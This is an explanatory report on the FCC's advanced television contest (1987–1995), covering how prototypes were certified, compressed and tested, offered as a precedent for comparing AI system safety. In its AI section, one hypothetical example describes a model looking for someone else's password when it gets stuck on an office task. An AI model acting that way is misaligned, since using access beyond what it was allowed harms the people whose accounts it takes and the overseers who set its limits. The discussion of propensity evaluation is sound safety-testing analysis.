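# The FCC's advanced television tests as a precedent for comparing the safety of AI systems

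## What were the FCC's advanced television tests, and why compare AI testing with them?

Between 1987 and 1995 an advisory committee of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates broadcasting, organized a contest among designs for high-definition television. Companies and one university built working prototypes, three laboratories measured how each performed, and a panel of experts compared the results. This process produced the digital standard that the FCC adopted in December 1996. The contest is a possible precedent for comparing the safety of AI systems. Several companies now offer powerful AI systems, and each vouches for the safety of its own, but governments have no settled way to tell which is safer.

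### Why the FCC acted in 1987

American television then ran on NTSC, an analog standard named after the National Television Systems Committee, the industry group that developed it. An analog signal varies continuously with the picture it carries, while a digital signal sends the picture as numbers. The FCC had adopted NTSC for black-and-white pictures in 1941 and for color in 1953. According to the Advisory Committee on Advanced Television Service's *Advisory Committee Final Report and Recommendation* (1995), the standard saw only minor improvements over the next four decades, chiefly stereo sound. High-definition television (HDTV) promised about twice the detail of NTSC both horizontally and vertically, a wider picture, and sound close to CD quality.

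Japan was well ahead in HDTV. Researchers at NHK, the Japanese public broadcaster, began work on it after the 1964 Tokyo Olympics, and Sony was selling high-definition studio equipment by 1984, according to *The Big Picture* (1990), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, the agency that advised Congress on technology. Industry in 19 European countries started its own crash program in 1986. In the United States, Zenith was the only significant American-owned company still making television sets. Richard Wiley, the lawyer who later chaired the Advisory Committee, recalled in TV Tech's *Richard Wiley Recalls The Grand Alliance On Its 25th Anniversary* that Congress and the FCC feared being left behind.

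The immediate push came from American broadcasters, whose narrower worry was losing spectrum. In early 1987 the FCC was considering whether to move part of the UHF television band to land mobile radio, the two-way radios that police cars and delivery fleets use. *The Creation of The ATSC Standard* (Hopkins, 1994) reports that the broadcasters feared this would shut them out of HDTV, and that they sponsored a demonstration in Washington to show that high definition could be broadcast over the air. The only working system was NHK's, which needed about 9 MHz, so the signal took up two neighboring channels. Soon afterwards a broadcasters' association and 57 other parties petitioned the FCC to open an inquiry, which it did in July 1987. In October, before any testing had begun, the FCC put off any decision on sharing more UHF channels with mobile radio until it had considered advanced television.

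They also wanted a second channel for each station. Joseph Flaherty, CBS's senior technology executive and a leading figure in the committee's technical work, explained why in *Digital television and HDTV in America* (1994). Cable and satellite companies could switch to digital service whenever they liked, but a local station's viewers owned NTSC sets, so it would have to send both NTSC and digital signals for some years. Flaherty called the extra channel "the key to terrestrial broadcasting's survival".

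### Six megahertz and a single standard

A television channel is a slice of the radio spectrum, 6 megahertz (MHz) wide in the United States. The width limits how much information a signal can carry, and a high-definition picture holds far more information than an NTSC picture. In 1987, Hopkins writes, the conventional wisdom was that HDTV would not fit in one channel. Japan and Europe turned to satellites, which use less crowded frequencies. Satellites did not suit the United States, where some 1,400 local stations had political weight and supplied local news. Wider channels were also impractical. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a 1988 FCC study in which 9 MHz channels might have forced a quarter of stations off the air.

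In September 1988 the FCC tentatively decided that any spectrum for the new service would come from the existing television bands, that owners of NTSC sets must keep their service at least during a transition, and that a new signal incompatible with those sets could take no more than 6 MHz. The FCC's *First Report and Order* (1990) announced that the FCC would choose a simulcast system, in which a new signal, designed independently of NTSC, would be broadcast on its own 6 MHz channel alongside the existing NTSC signal. Finding a second channel for every station meant placing new signals among the old ones, including on channels that the rules had kept empty to prevent interference. How much interference a system caused, and how well it tolerated interference from other signals, therefore mattered as much as its picture quality.

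The country also needed one system, because a television set is little use unless stations send a signal it can decode. Set makers, stations and program producers each had reason to wait for the others to invest. The FCC had tried leaving such a choice to the market in 1982, after failing to settle on a standard for stereo sound on AM radio. Several incompatible systems appeared, and AM stereo spread very slowly. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the FCC had struggled to choose partly because it had incomplete information on how the systems performed, and test data gathered under differing conditions were contradictory. Companies that stood to lose also fought its tentative findings fiercely. The failure of AM stereo reflected poor comparative evaluation (testing several systems under the same conditions in order to rank them or choose between them) as well as the FCC's lack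 of resolve.

The FCC's *Broadcast Services; Television Broadcast Stations; TV Transmission Standards* (1997), which published the final decision, reports that cable and computer companies opposed a government-imposed television standard. They argued that the industry had enough incentive to agree on one by itself. The FCC mostly disagreed, but it left one layer of the standard, the video formats, to voluntary agreement.

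### The Advisory Committee and its laboratories

The FCC set up its Advisory Committee on Advanced Television Service in the autumn of 1987. The charter gave the committee the broad task of advising on "the facts and circumstances regarding advanced television systems", and an agreement with the FCC and the test laboratories in late 1990 narrowed the work to recommending a technical standard. The committee could only recommend one, because the FCC alone had legal authority to set a broadcasting standard. The committee's chairman, Richard Wiley, had chaired the FCC from 1974 to 1977 and was by then in private law practice. He was not an engineer, and he told TV Tech that he had no favorite among the entries.

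The FCC appointed 25 members from broadcasting, cable, consumer electronics, satellite broadcasting, program production, film and the telephone business. Most were senior executives, including the media owner Rupert Murdoch. The FCC left out the computer industry, which it did not then expect advanced television to affect much. Computer companies joined in later, and their industry eventually got two seats. But in 1996, objections from computer companies and film makers to the recommended standard delayed its adoption until the parties struck a deal.

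The full committee met about once a year. Volunteers, more than 1,000 by some estimates, did the work in three subcommittees (Planning, Systems and Implementation) and smaller working parties. Some were engineers from the proponents, the companies and consortia that entered systems in the tests. Hopkins, who chaired one of the working parties, says these engineers were welcome because they were often the most perceptive critics of their rivals' designs. But nobody with ties to a proponent sat on the Special Panel, the expert group that compared the test results in February 1993.

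Federal law required open meetings, and Wiley credits them with much of the result because a company's expert had to defend a position in front of everyone else's experts, which pushed people toward agreement. The Office of Technology Assessment, writing while the tests were still in preparation, had reservations about the process. Although the meetings were open, most participants represented manufacturers or media companies, labor and consumer groups found it hard to take part, and large firms could afford to send more staff and commission more studies.

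The money came from the same industries. The Advisory Committee reported that it received no funding from the FCC or any other government body. Its members paid for postage, photocopying and telephone calls with two rounds of donations totaling $134,000. The FCC did supply meeting rooms and staff time, which the charter had estimated at $10,000 and three person-years.

The testing itself cost far more, and three laboratories shared it:

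- The Advanced Television Test Center, a private non-profit organization in Alexandria, Virginia, ran the broadcast tests. Broadcasters and electronics industry bodies established it in 1988. It spent over $15 million from its sponsors and $7.5 million in fees from the proponents, so the entrants covered up to a third of the bill for their own examination.
- CableLabs, the research consortium of American cable operators, ran the cable tests from a facility in the same building.
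- The Advanced Television Evaluation Laboratory in Ottawa, which belonged to Canada's Department of Communications, showed pictures to ordinary viewers from both countries and collected their judgments.

The only government laboratory in the American contest was Canadian. TV Tech's *ATTC Closing Marks End of An Era*, written by a former employee, describes the Alexandria center as independent and nonpartisan. The center's sponsors had reason to want honest results, because stations would have to use whichever system won. But the sponsors were not entirely separate from the competitors, since NBC, for one, belonged to a consortium that entered a system.

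### From inquiry to standard

The Advisory Committee's final report, Hopkins and the FCC's own orders give the main dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1987 | The FCC opens its inquiry into advanced television |
| November 1987 | The Advisory Committee holds its first meeting |
| September 1988 | The FCC limits any new incompatible signal to 6 MHz |
| November 1988 | Experts question the proponents for a week and weed out unworkable proposals |
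| June 1990 | The first all-digital design enters the contest |
| August 1990 | The FCC decides in favor of a simulcast system |
| Mid-1991 to end of 1992 | The laboratories test six systems |
| February 1993 | The Special Panel compares the results |
| May 1993 | The makers of the four digital systems form the Grand Alliance and propose a merged system |
| March to August 1995 | The laboratories test the merged system; field tests follow in Charlotte, North Carolina, in July and August |
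| November 1995 | The Advisory Committee recommends the digital standard to the FCC |
| December 1996 | The FCC adopts it, without the video formats |

Under the original plan, the FCC would have chosen a standard in the second quarter of 1993, so the decision came about three and a half years late. The Advisory Committee attributed at least two years of delay to the arrival of digital designs, and thought the wait was well worth it.

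### The question for AI

An AI model is a computer program that a developer trains on large amounts of data instead of writing out its behavior rule by rule. The models that most concern governments produce text and computer code, and many can also operate other software on a user's behalf. An AI system is a model plus whatever its developer adds to it, such as standing instructions, tools, and filters that block certain requests. An AI evaluation tests how a model or system behaves. Testers give it tasks or place it in a situation, then record and score the outcome. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare many models.

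Evaluations of AI systems can measure capability, which is what a system can do when pushed, or propensity, which is what it tends to do when left to act. Capability is about what is possible, so testers measuring it supply tools, hints and repeated attempts. For example, a model may be capable of breaking into a poorly secured computer, and its propensity shows in whether it looks for someone else's password when it gets stuck without one on an ordinary office task. A very capable system with good tendencies may do less harm than a moderately capable one with bad tendencies, so a capability score alone does not show which of two systems is safer. The television tests had no close equivalent to measuring propensity, because a transmitter has no tendencies of its own.

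The FCC's position in 1987 resembled that of governments dealing with AI today. Rival companies knew their own products much better than the government did, and each had an interest in the outcome. The agency had also already failed to settle on an AM stereo standard using scattered test results gathered under differing conditions. For advanced television, it had every company's hardware tested in the same laboratories, under a published plan, at the industry's expense. Several governments now have bodies that test AI models, and the precedent raises the question of whether one of them could go further and hold a public contest to choose the safest of several AI systems. A country needs one broadcast standard but can use many AI systems side by side, so the winner might receive a government contract or permission for some sensitive use, rather than becoming the national standard.

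The FCC convened the advanced television tests, but industry ran them and paid for most of them. The laboratories tested the systems one at a time because test equipment and space were in short supply. Viewers compared each system's output with the same studio-quality reference picture, never with a rival system's output.

Narrow-MUSE, NHK's entry, was the only analog high-definition system left when testing began. The Special Panel dropped it more because of its spectrum use than its picture quality. The FCC had ruled years earlier that the new service must fit within the existing television bands, and Narrow-MUSE could not provide a second channel for every station.

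## How did an all-digital system enter a contest planned for analog ones?

The Advisory Committee expected to choose among improved analog systems. Wiley told TV Tech that at the start "nobody had digital in mind". The committee received about 23 concepts, many of which existed only on paper. According to its final report, all of them used analog video transmission.

### The first proposals

Designers had three broad ways to send a better picture over the air. One was enhanced NTSC, which kept the existing signal and added extra picture information inside it. Old sets ignored the extra information, while new sets used it to show a wider and somewhat sharper picture. Tanner, in *Advanced Television Research Activities at CableLabs* (1991), put the resolution of these systems at something less than twice that of NTSC in each direction, which is short of high definition.

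Augmentation systems also kept the NTSC signal, but they sent the missing detail in additional spectrum. The David Sarnoff Research Center, formerly the laboratory of the television maker RCA, proposed both types. Its first system fitted an enhanced picture into one ordinary channel. Its second added a 6 MHz channel of detail, which a new set would combine with the first channel to make a high-definition picture.

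Simulcast systems, which put a wholly new signal on a second channel, left the designer free to ignore the technology of 1953.

Hopkins counted the proposals under discussion in the United States year by year.

| Year | Enhanced NTSC | Augmentation | Simulcast | Satellite and other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1987 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 1989 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 21 |
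| Early 1990 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 1991, as testing began | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

Other participants gave different counts. Flaherty counted nine proposals still under consideration in 1990, only two of them simulcast. All agree that the number of proposals fell sharply within about a year.

Scrutiny eliminated some of the proposals. At the November 1988 meeting, which participants nicknamed "Hell Week", each proponent had half a day to present a block diagram and answer questions from a room of engineers. A proposal survived if the experts thought that it could work and that its backers had the means to build it. Mergers reduced the number further, as Zenith teamed up with AT&T, and Sarnoff joined NBC and the European manufacturers Philips and Thomson. Faroudja Research, a small company with an improved version of NTSC, pulled out in 1990 because it believed it could sell its system without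 FCC approval. The last enhanced system, Sarnoff's, went through laboratory testing, but in March 1992 its proponents asked the committee not to report or consider the results.

### Why a rule about spectrum made room for digital

By the spring of 1990 the FCC had indicated that it favored simulcasting, and it made the decision formal that August. It reasoned that a signal free of NTSC's limitations could deliver a better picture and that broadcasters would pay for one change of equipment instead of two. The main argument against augmentation was that too many stations lacked room for extra spectrum beside their existing channel. Even with stations on the same channel as close as 100 miles apart, the closest spacing that seemed feasible, only about 79 percent of stations could have had an adjacent 3 MHz, and about 73 percent an adjacent 6 MHz. The other stations would have needed spectrum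 elsewhere in the band, and their viewers would have needed sets with a second tuner.

This reasoning did not favor digital transmission. The FCC took no position on any particular system and mentioned digital television only once in the order, allowing that "a new fully digital system could be conceived" and might need more time. It did not mention that a company had proposed one in June.

The decision nonetheless suited a digital design well. An enhanced or augmentation system had to include a signal that a 1953 color set could display, so it could never be fully digital. A simulcast system had no such requirement, and the FCC had fixed the size of its channel but left the method open. The system had to fit a picture that would ordinarily occupy more than 30 MHz into 6 MHz and operate on formerly empty channels without interfering with their neighbors, which required heavy compression and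 low transmitting power.

### General Instrument's entry and its rivals' response

General Instrument made cable television equipment and the scrambling systems that satellite programmers used to block non-subscribers. Few people in the industry considered it a serious contender in high-definition television. Cablefax describes a secret project in General Instrument's San Diego laboratories, and Wolpin (2003) identifies Woo Paik as the engineer at its center.

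General Instrument nearly missed the contest. Wiley recalled that Flaherty told him about a digital system at a conference in New York. Wiley replied that its makers should come forward at once, because entries closed on June 1, 1990. Just before Memorial Day, General Instrument's engineers came to Washington and showed him their work. He asked for a check for $175,000, the testing fee every entrant paid. Tech Monitor also gives June 1 as the deadline and reports that the company filed that day, but Flaherty placed the filing four weeks before the deadline.

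Rivals doubted General Instrument's claim, and many wondered whether the company could produce a working machine in time for the tests, according to Physics Today's *Future of Electronics Companies at Stake in Development of New TV Systems* (1991). The rivals still moved quickly to match the claim. The Sarnoff group announced an all-digital system in November 1990, and Zenith and AT&T followed in December. Both teams had been working on designs that were part analog and part digital. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had entered an analog system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *MIT, General Instruments Merge HDTV Efforts* (1991), but it joined forces with General Instrument at the end of January 1991. The alliance gave General Instrument a second slot in the test schedule and six more months to prepare for it.

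Within eight months, three of the four other high-definition proponents had gone digital. Only NHK kept its analog design, Narrow-MUSE. Its heavy investment in the technology probably made a fresh start unattractive. Physics Today put Japanese spending on advanced television at around $1 billion, and Narrow-MUSE was derived from a satellite system that NHK already had working.

All three companies that switched to digital changed their designs after the June deadline. If the organizers had held each company to its original entry, the laboratories would have tested one digital system against several that their makers had abandoned.

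### How high definition fits into 6 MHz

*DigiCipher HDTV* (1991), General Instrument's technical description of its first entry, sets out the method in detail. Each digital picture was a grid of dots, or pixels, 1,408 across and 960 down, about 1.35 million in all. The system sent 29.97 complete pictures, or frames, per second, which makes roughly 40.5 million pixels a second.

Describing a pixel takes three numbers, one for brightness and two for color, or 24 bits at 8 bits each. Because the eye sees fine detail mostly in brightness, DigiCipher kept only a quarter of the color samples horizontally and half vertically. Each color signal then had one-eighth as many samples as brightness, or one bit per pixel on average. This cut the total to 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 bits per pixel, and the stream to about 405 million bits a second (Mbit/s). Later steps reduced the stream by another factor of about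 23, to 17.47 Mbit/s, or less than half a bit per pixel.

The largest reduction in data came from the similarity between one frame and the next. The encoder, the machine at the station, divided the picture into rectangles 32 pixels wide and 16 high. For each rectangle, it searched the previous frame for the best match, up to about 32 pixels to either side and 8 up or down. It then sent a 10-bit instruction giving the position of the match, plus the difference between the match and the actual picture. If a car moved across the screen, the receiver could shift the old image of the car and correct only the errors. When the previous frame did not help, as after a cut to a new scene, the encoder sent the affected parts without using it. It also refreshed every part of the picture in this way at least once every 0.37 seconds, so that a viewer who had just changed channels would not wait long for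 an image. This refreshing made the compression about 9 percent less efficient.

Next came the discrete cosine transform, a piece of mathematics that re-describes a small block of the image as a sum of patterns, from a flat tone up to fine stripes. For a block of N by N pixels, with N equal to 8, the amount F of each pattern is:

F(u,v) = (4/N²) C(u) C(v) Σᵢ Σⱼ f(i,j) cos[(2i+1)uπ/2N] cos[(2j+1)vπ/2N]

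Here f(i,j) is the value of the pixel in row i and column j, and the sums run over all 64 pixels. The numbers u and v show how fine the pattern is vertically and horizontally, and C is 1/√2 when its argument is zero and 1 otherwise. The transform turns 64 numbers into 64 others, so it saves no data by itself. It is useful because, in most pictures, a few of the 64 new numbers hold nearly all the content. A perfectly even patch of sky, for example, produces a single non-zero number.

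The encoder then discarded precision where viewers would be least likely to notice. It divided each of the 64 numbers by a fixed weight, from 16 for broad patterns up to 83 for the finest detail, and rounded the result. A value of 32 would come out as 2 in a broad pattern and as zero in the finest one. A second divisor rose and fell with the complexity of the scene, which kept the stream at a constant rate. If the encoder rounded too coarsely, the edges of the blocks would begin to show.

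Entropy coding then compressed the remaining data without further loss by giving common values short codes, as Morse code does with common letters. DigiCipher read the 64 numbers from broad patterns to fine ones and coded each non-zero value together with the count of zeros before it. The most common combination took 2 bits plus one for the sign, and rare ones took up to 22. One short code indicated that the rest of the block was zeros.

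Once video is compressed, a wrong bit can damage a whole block, and the damage can persist because each frame builds on the last. DigiCipher therefore added error-correction bits, calculated from the data, which let the receiver find and repair most mistakes. These bits made up a quarter of everything it transmitted.

| Stage | Mbit/s |
|---|---|
| Full color, 24 bits a pixel | about 972 |
| After reducing color detail, 10 bits a pixel | about 405 |
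| After compression | 17.47 |
| With sound, text and control data | 18.22 |
| With error correction, as transmitted | 24.39 |

To send 24.39 Mbit/s in a 6 MHz channel, the transmitter switched among 32 states about 4.9 million times a second, with each state representing five bits. General Instrument calculated that reception would be essentially error-free above a carrier-to-noise ratio (signal strength relative to background noise) of 16.5 decibels. It also offered a 16-state mode that worked down to 12.5 decibels, so its signal reached farther at the same power. That mode left only 12.59 Mbit/s for video, which made the picture slightly worse. The company expected most broadcasters to prefer the better picture and chose the 32-state mode for the main tests, "with some difficulty".

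### How the organizers adapted

In 1988, before the digital entry, the Systems Subcommittee had decided to test only systems that existed as hardware. The rule proved useful because computer simulation, which General Instrument had used extensively to refine its design, could show what compression did to a few seconds of video but not whether a receiver would hold a picture through real interference. The rule also made it unnecessary to settle the argument about General Instrument's credibility, since the company and the rivals who had copied its approach each had to deliver a machine.

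Wiley said the committee had spent years developing analog test procedures and then had to redo them. An analog picture gets gradually snowier as the signal weakens, but a digital picture can stay clean until there are too many errors to correct, and then it vanishes. Engineers call this the cliff effect. A procedure built around gradual decline would miss the point at which a digital system failed. Wayne Luplow, who ran Zenith's high-definition research, warned of the cliff effect in a 1991 article that Cripps (1999) reprinted in *1991 Fall*, though he attributed the problem to his competitors' digital systems and not to his own.

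Flaherty put the delay at about six months as of 1991. The Advisory Committee's later figure of at least two years includes the redesign and retesting that followed the first round.

In late 1990 the FCC, the Advisory Committee and the laboratories also signed an agreement on how to handle later inventions. The committee had to look for advances that offered important public benefits and were "sufficiently concrete" for laboratories to test alongside the existing entries. By early 1992 it had to report on whether to test them and how that would affect the schedule. In early 1992 it found no such advances. Later that year it rejected a few recent proposals as too undeveloped, and in 1994 and 1995 it considered a rival transmission method under the same agreement.

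General Instrument had entered its digital system months before this clause, under the ordinary deadline, and was admitted because a chairman was willing to follow up on a rumor. The clause made the same openness to newcomers a formal duty, but only if they were ready when the laboratories were.

### Did the contest cause the shift?

Much of the technology came from outside the contest. Engineers had been studying video compression for years, and an international group was already drafting the MPEG standard, which the Sarnoff group adapted for its entry. *A Digital Augmentation Approach to HDTV* (1990) describes a coder, intended as an add-on to enhanced NTSC, that cut the data for a high-definition picture by 20 to 1, to about 20 Mbit/s. Zenith and AT&T had agreed to develop a partly digital system in early 1989. Cable companies, General Instrument's main customers, wanted digital compression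 so they could fit several ordinary programs into one channel. Tanner thought this was perhaps a hotter topic in the cable industry in 1991 than high definition. General Instrument would have had reason to work on compression even without the FCC contest.

There is also good evidence that the contest pushed broadcasting toward digital. According to TV Tech's *The American DTV Platform*, some engineers on the early systems realized that analog transmission could not meet the FCC's interference requirements across the whole country, and started looking for a digital solution. In 1991 the Zenith and Sarnoff engineers claimed that their new designs offered full high definition in 6 MHz and little interference with NTSC, which were the advantages the rules rewarded. Without the contest, it is hard to explain why established companies abandoned designs they had spent years on, within months of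 a rival's entry and with laboratory test dates approaching.

Japan and Europe, whose satellite systems had wider channels, stayed with analog transmission until well after the American entrants had switched. This is only a rough comparison, because they had also started earlier and committed large sums to analog equipment, which would have slowed their move to digital under any rules. The evidence suggests that the contest did not produce digital compression but did hasten its use in broadcasting, because analog designs struggled to meet the channel limit and no American entrant could risk being the last one using analog.

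## How were the rival television systems tested?

### Certification and the test plan

A proposal that survived the November 1988 meeting received only a "pre-certification". Final certification came about three months before the system's laboratory tests. According to Hopkins, a task force first met the proponent many times to learn in detail how the system worked and to propose tests suited to it. The proponent had to disclose far more at this stage than it had in 1988. A working party then certified the system if its experts understood the design and believed the machine would be ready on schedule.

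Three working parties wrote the general test plan. James (1992), in *CableLabs ATV Testing Status Report*, explains that one drew up the criteria, a second wrote the broadcast tests and a third wrote the cable tests. Two laboratories in Alexandria, the Advanced Television Test Center and CableLabs, compared the documents and removed the duplicates. The Test Center measured picture detail and ran the broadcast tests and the tests that mattered to both industries. CableLabs ran the tests that concerned only cable. Both laboratories tested the same machine, which reduced the proponents' costs and meant that the broadcast and cable results applied to the same system.

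The planners set no minimum performance requirements, so a bad result on one test could count against a system but not disqualify it. At the end, the committee would look for the best compromise between resistance to interference and the quality of picture and sound. It would send the best system to field tests in Charlotte and keep the second-best as a backup in case the first failed there.

### One system at a time

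Proponents brought their prototypes to Alexandria in a fixed order. Physics Today (1991) printed the schedule shortly before testing was due to start. The line counts in the table include lines that carry no picture. An interlaced system sends odd and even lines in alternate passes, while a progressive system sends every line in each pass.

| Order | System | Proponent | Format | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
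| 1 | Advanced Compatible Television (enhanced NTSC) | Sarnoff group | 525 lines, progressive | April 12, 1991 |
| 2 | Narrow-MUSE | NHK | 1,125 lines, interlaced | June 19, 1991 |
| 3 | DigiCipher | General Instrument and MIT | 1,050 lines, interlaced | September 3, 1991 |
| 4 | Digital Spectrum Compatible HDTV (DSC-HDTV) | Zenith and AT&T | 787.5 lines, progressive | October 31, 1991 |
| 5 | Advanced Digital HDTV (AD-HDTV) | Sarnoff group | 1,050 lines, interlaced | January 8, 1992 |
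| 6 | Channel Compatible DigiCipher (CCDC) | General Instrument and MIT | 787.5 lines, progressive | March 10, 1992 |

Testing began on July 12, 1991, three months late, and a new system followed about every two months, according to *Comparison of Proposed ATV Systems* (James, 1993). The delay then grew. The Los Angeles Times' *TECHNOLOGY* column reported on August 21, 1992, that AD-HDTV had finished two months of tests, so it had started roughly five months late.

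Each system spent about two months in Alexandria. The Ottawa laboratory then needed about two more months to run viewing sessions with videotapes that the Alexandria staff had made during their tests. The entries used four different picture formats, and no single recorder handled them all, so the test center commissioned a converter from the instrument maker Tektronix. *Use of the ATTC/Tektronix Format Converter in ATV Testing*, by Crosby and Rhodes, describes how the converter sampled each system's picture, packed the samples into the form required by a digital recorder for 1,125-line video, and unpacked them on playback.

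Scoring each system against the studio reference picture measured small differences between rivals less precisely than comparing them directly would have. Suppose a panel's average score for one system has a standard error of s, meaning that chance typically shifts the score by about that much. The gap between two separately scored systems then has a standard error of √(s² + s²), or about 1.4s. With the same number of judgments as one of those panels, viewers comparing the two systems directly would measure the gap with an error of s. Matching that precision through the reference would take twice as many judgments of each system, or four times as many in total as the direct comparison.

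Testing the systems one after another also made it harder to separate differences between them from the effects of when each was tested. Later entrants had more time to find faults in their machines, and the laboratory staff had more practice by then. One season's panel might also judge more harshly than another's. The reference picture corrected for some of these effects, because a harsh panel would probably mark the reference down too.

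In return, the organizers got a workable schedule, because they did not need five finished machines in one building on the same day, and a late entrant did not invalidate work already done on the others. Five systems needed five comparisons with the reference, while comparing every pair would have taken ten. The reference also showed how far each picture fell short of studio quality, which a ranking alone could not do, since all five might have been poor.

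The reference also made later comparisons possible. When laboratories tested the merged system in 1995, the Advisory Committee on Advanced Television Service compared its scores with those of the four earlier digital systems without rebuilding the earlier systems. The comparison covered only the ten test sequences used in both rounds, out of 26 in the second round.

### How viewers judged the pictures

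The test center measured the finest detail that each system could show horizontally, vertically and diagonally, in still and moving patterns, for both brightness and color. These measurements could not show whether people would like the picture, so the organizers also used human judges. *The HDTV Broadcast Standard* (Chopra, Corriveau and colleagues, 1998), the Ottawa laboratory's own account, lists three kinds of viewing test. They covered pictures under good reception (called basic received quality), pictures damaged by noise or interference, and pictures that a receiver had converted from one scanning format to another.

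The method for testing basic quality had an international model. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio and telecommunications, recommended a "double-stimulus" method for high-definition pictures, with the studio standard as the reference (ITU 1992). Viewers see the same scene twice, once from the studio source and once from the system under test, without knowing which is which. They mark each version on a continuous line divided into five grades: excellent, good, fair, poor and bad. The system's score is the difference between the two marks. In the Ottawa results, one grade was 20 points on a 100-point line, so a system 0.3 grade below the reference was six points behind it.

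A second five-grade scale, for damage to the picture, runs from imperceptible to very annoying. Both scales appear in ITU's *Methodology for the subjective assessment of the quality of television pictures* (2009), a later edition of a recommendation that dates from 1974.

The test material included photographs, a computer-drawn still, moving scenes from video cameras, film transferred to video, and a computer-generated moving sequence. Analysts averaged the grades over the scenes in each category, and then over all the scenes. These averages depend on the mix of scenes, because a system that handled still pictures well might do worse on moving ones. They can also hide a bad failure on a single scene. In 1995 the merged system averaged only 0.15 grade below the reference, but in one of its two scanning modes it scored 1.3 grades below it on a still picture with noise closing in from the sides.

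The organizers added tests aimed at known weaknesses of compression. They used noisy source material, abrupt cuts between scenes, sequences designed to overload the encoder, and pictures that had been encoded and decoded more than once, as happens when a network sends programs to a local station.

Expert observers also watched the pictures, and they had more reservations than the averages suggested. James reports that they thought the systems performed very well but did not think the quality was good enough for the general public. They expected some side effects of compression, unnoticed at first, to become annoying over longer viewing. Short clips cannot show whether that would happen. For the merged system in 1995, the organizers added program-length viewing, including a 50-minute reel of varied material and a second reel with excerpts from *The Hunt for Red October*.

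### Noise, echoes and interference

A transmission test began by finding the threshold of visibility, the level of interference at which damage to the picture just becomes noticeable. Engineers raised and lowered the interference around that level while expert observers voted on whether they could see the damage. Under the 1990 agreement with the laboratories, FCC staff could sit on this expert panel. The observers also found the level that made the picture unwatchable, called the point of unusability, and several levels in between. Staff then recorded the picture at those levels in random order alongside undamaged pictures, and non-expert viewers rated how annoying the damage was.

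In laboratory tests, all four digital systems went from a clean picture to an unusable one within less than 2 decibels of change in the carrier-to-noise ratio, a sudden failure known as the cliff effect (Hopkins, republished in HDTV Magazine, 2005). Narrow-MUSE's picture worsened gradually, so a single threshold described it badly. For noise on cable, James compared the digital systems' threshold of visibility with the level at which viewers found Narrow-MUSE's picture "slightly annoying". This was a sensible way to compare two kinds of failure, but a different choice of level would have changed Narrow-MUSE's figure.

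The broadcast tests covered the main ways in which reception goes wrong:

- Random noise, which swamps a weak signal far from the transmitter.
- Multipath, in which a signal reaches the antenna both directly and by bouncing off buildings or hills. The laboratory tested fixed echoes and also flutter, in which the echoes change from moment to moment.
- Impulse noise, meaning short bursts of the kind that electrical equipment produces.
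- Interference from other stations, and interference that the new signal would cause to them.

The interference tests took the most work. The laboratory measured how the new signal affected NTSC, how NTSC affected the new signal, and how one new signal affected another. It did so for stations on the same channel and on the channels just below and above. It also tested nine "taboo" channels, which FCC rules kept free of nearby stations because ordinary receivers were poor at rejecting signals on them.

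The engineers expressed each result as the ratio of wanted to unwanted signal power at which interference reached the limit. For example, an NTSC signal had to be about 35 decibels stronger than a digital signal on the same channel, or roughly 3,000 times as powerful. A digital signal had to be only 0.5 to 8.1 decibels stronger than an NTSC signal on the same channel, or about 1.1 to 6.5 times as powerful, depending on the system. These ratios determined how far apart stations would have to be.

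Other tests imitated ordinary use. Staff lowered the signal until the picture failed, then raised it and watched how each system recovered. A set at the edge of a station's range might lose and recover its picture many times in an evening. Staff also timed how long each system took to show a recognizable picture after a channel change. They combined noise with interference from another station, since a home may well have both.

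Cable networks pass dozens of channels through long chains of amplifiers, which mix the channels and create stray signals. CableLabs produced these stray signals in channel 12, with no other carrier there, and added them to the new signal in growing amounts. It made them first from NTSC channels, then from an equal mix of NTSC and new signals, and then from new signals alone, to cover the years before, during and after the changeover. CableLabs also sent each signal through 20 kilometers of optical fiber and through a model neighborhood network, where cables of random length attached to twelve connection points 60 feet apart produced many small echoes.

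### From laboratory numbers to service areas

The FCC needed to know how many stations could have a second channel and how many viewers each would reach. Laboratory tests could not measure this for the whole country, so the committee's spectrum working party built a computer model. According to Hopkins, it combined a method for allotting channels, devised by FCC staff, with the working party's own model of service and interference.

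The first step was to work out how strong a signal a home would need. The modelers used one set of assumptions about receivers for all systems and added each system's own thresholds from the laboratory. At UHF, the calculation for a system that needed a carrier-to-noise ratio of 16 decibels went as follows:

- Background noise in a 6 MHz channel is −106.2 dBm, meaning decibels relative to one milliwatt.
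- The receiver adds 10 decibels of noise, and the signal must be 16 decibels above the total, so it must reach the set at −80.2 dBm.
- The cable from the antenna loses 4 decibels and the antenna gains 10, so the antenna needs the equivalent of −86.2 dBm.
- A conversion factor of 130.7 turns this into a field strength of 44.5 decibels relative to one microvolt per meter.

A system that needed 18.4 decibels would require a field strength of 46.9 on the same assumptions. To cover the same homes, its transmitter would need about 1.7 times the power. The calculation also assumed a good directional antenna, which many homes would not have.

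The modelers then applied the thresholds to the 1,657 television stations that existed or had applications pending in the FCC's database on August 1, 1992. They gave each new station the same site and antenna height as its old station. They first ran the program with NTSC to get a baseline. The program then searched, station by station, for a channel on which the new station would match or exceed the old one's service area, the area it could reach after allowing for interference.

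The program produced two main measures for each system. The accommodation percentage was the share of existing stations that could receive a new channel, and the service area was the territory each new station would cover. The program could find channels for more stations by shrinking some new stations' coverage or allowing new interference with some existing stations, so a high accommodation percentage alone did not mean that a system was harmless to existing viewers.

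The working party ran the model with new stations in both the VHF and UHF bands, and again with UHF alone. In each case it counted interference from the same channel only, and then from the same and neighboring channels together. It also recalculated the results with the taboo channels included. It ranked these versions in advance, giving priority to the one that counted the same and neighboring channels, so that it was harder for anyone to pick the version that favored a particular system.

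The results were estimates for a national broadcasting plan that did not yet exist, and a field test of one transmitter could not have checked most of them. They were still much more useful than a threshold in decibels, because the model converted a measurement that only engineers could interpret into a number of stations and an area of coverage, the things the FCC had to decide about.

### The ten selection criteria

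A working party chose ten criteria in three groups and, according to Hopkins, drafted their definitions before the first test data were available. Only two of the ten criteria were based directly on tests of the systems.

| Group | Criterion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum utilization | Service area | Computer model using laboratory results |
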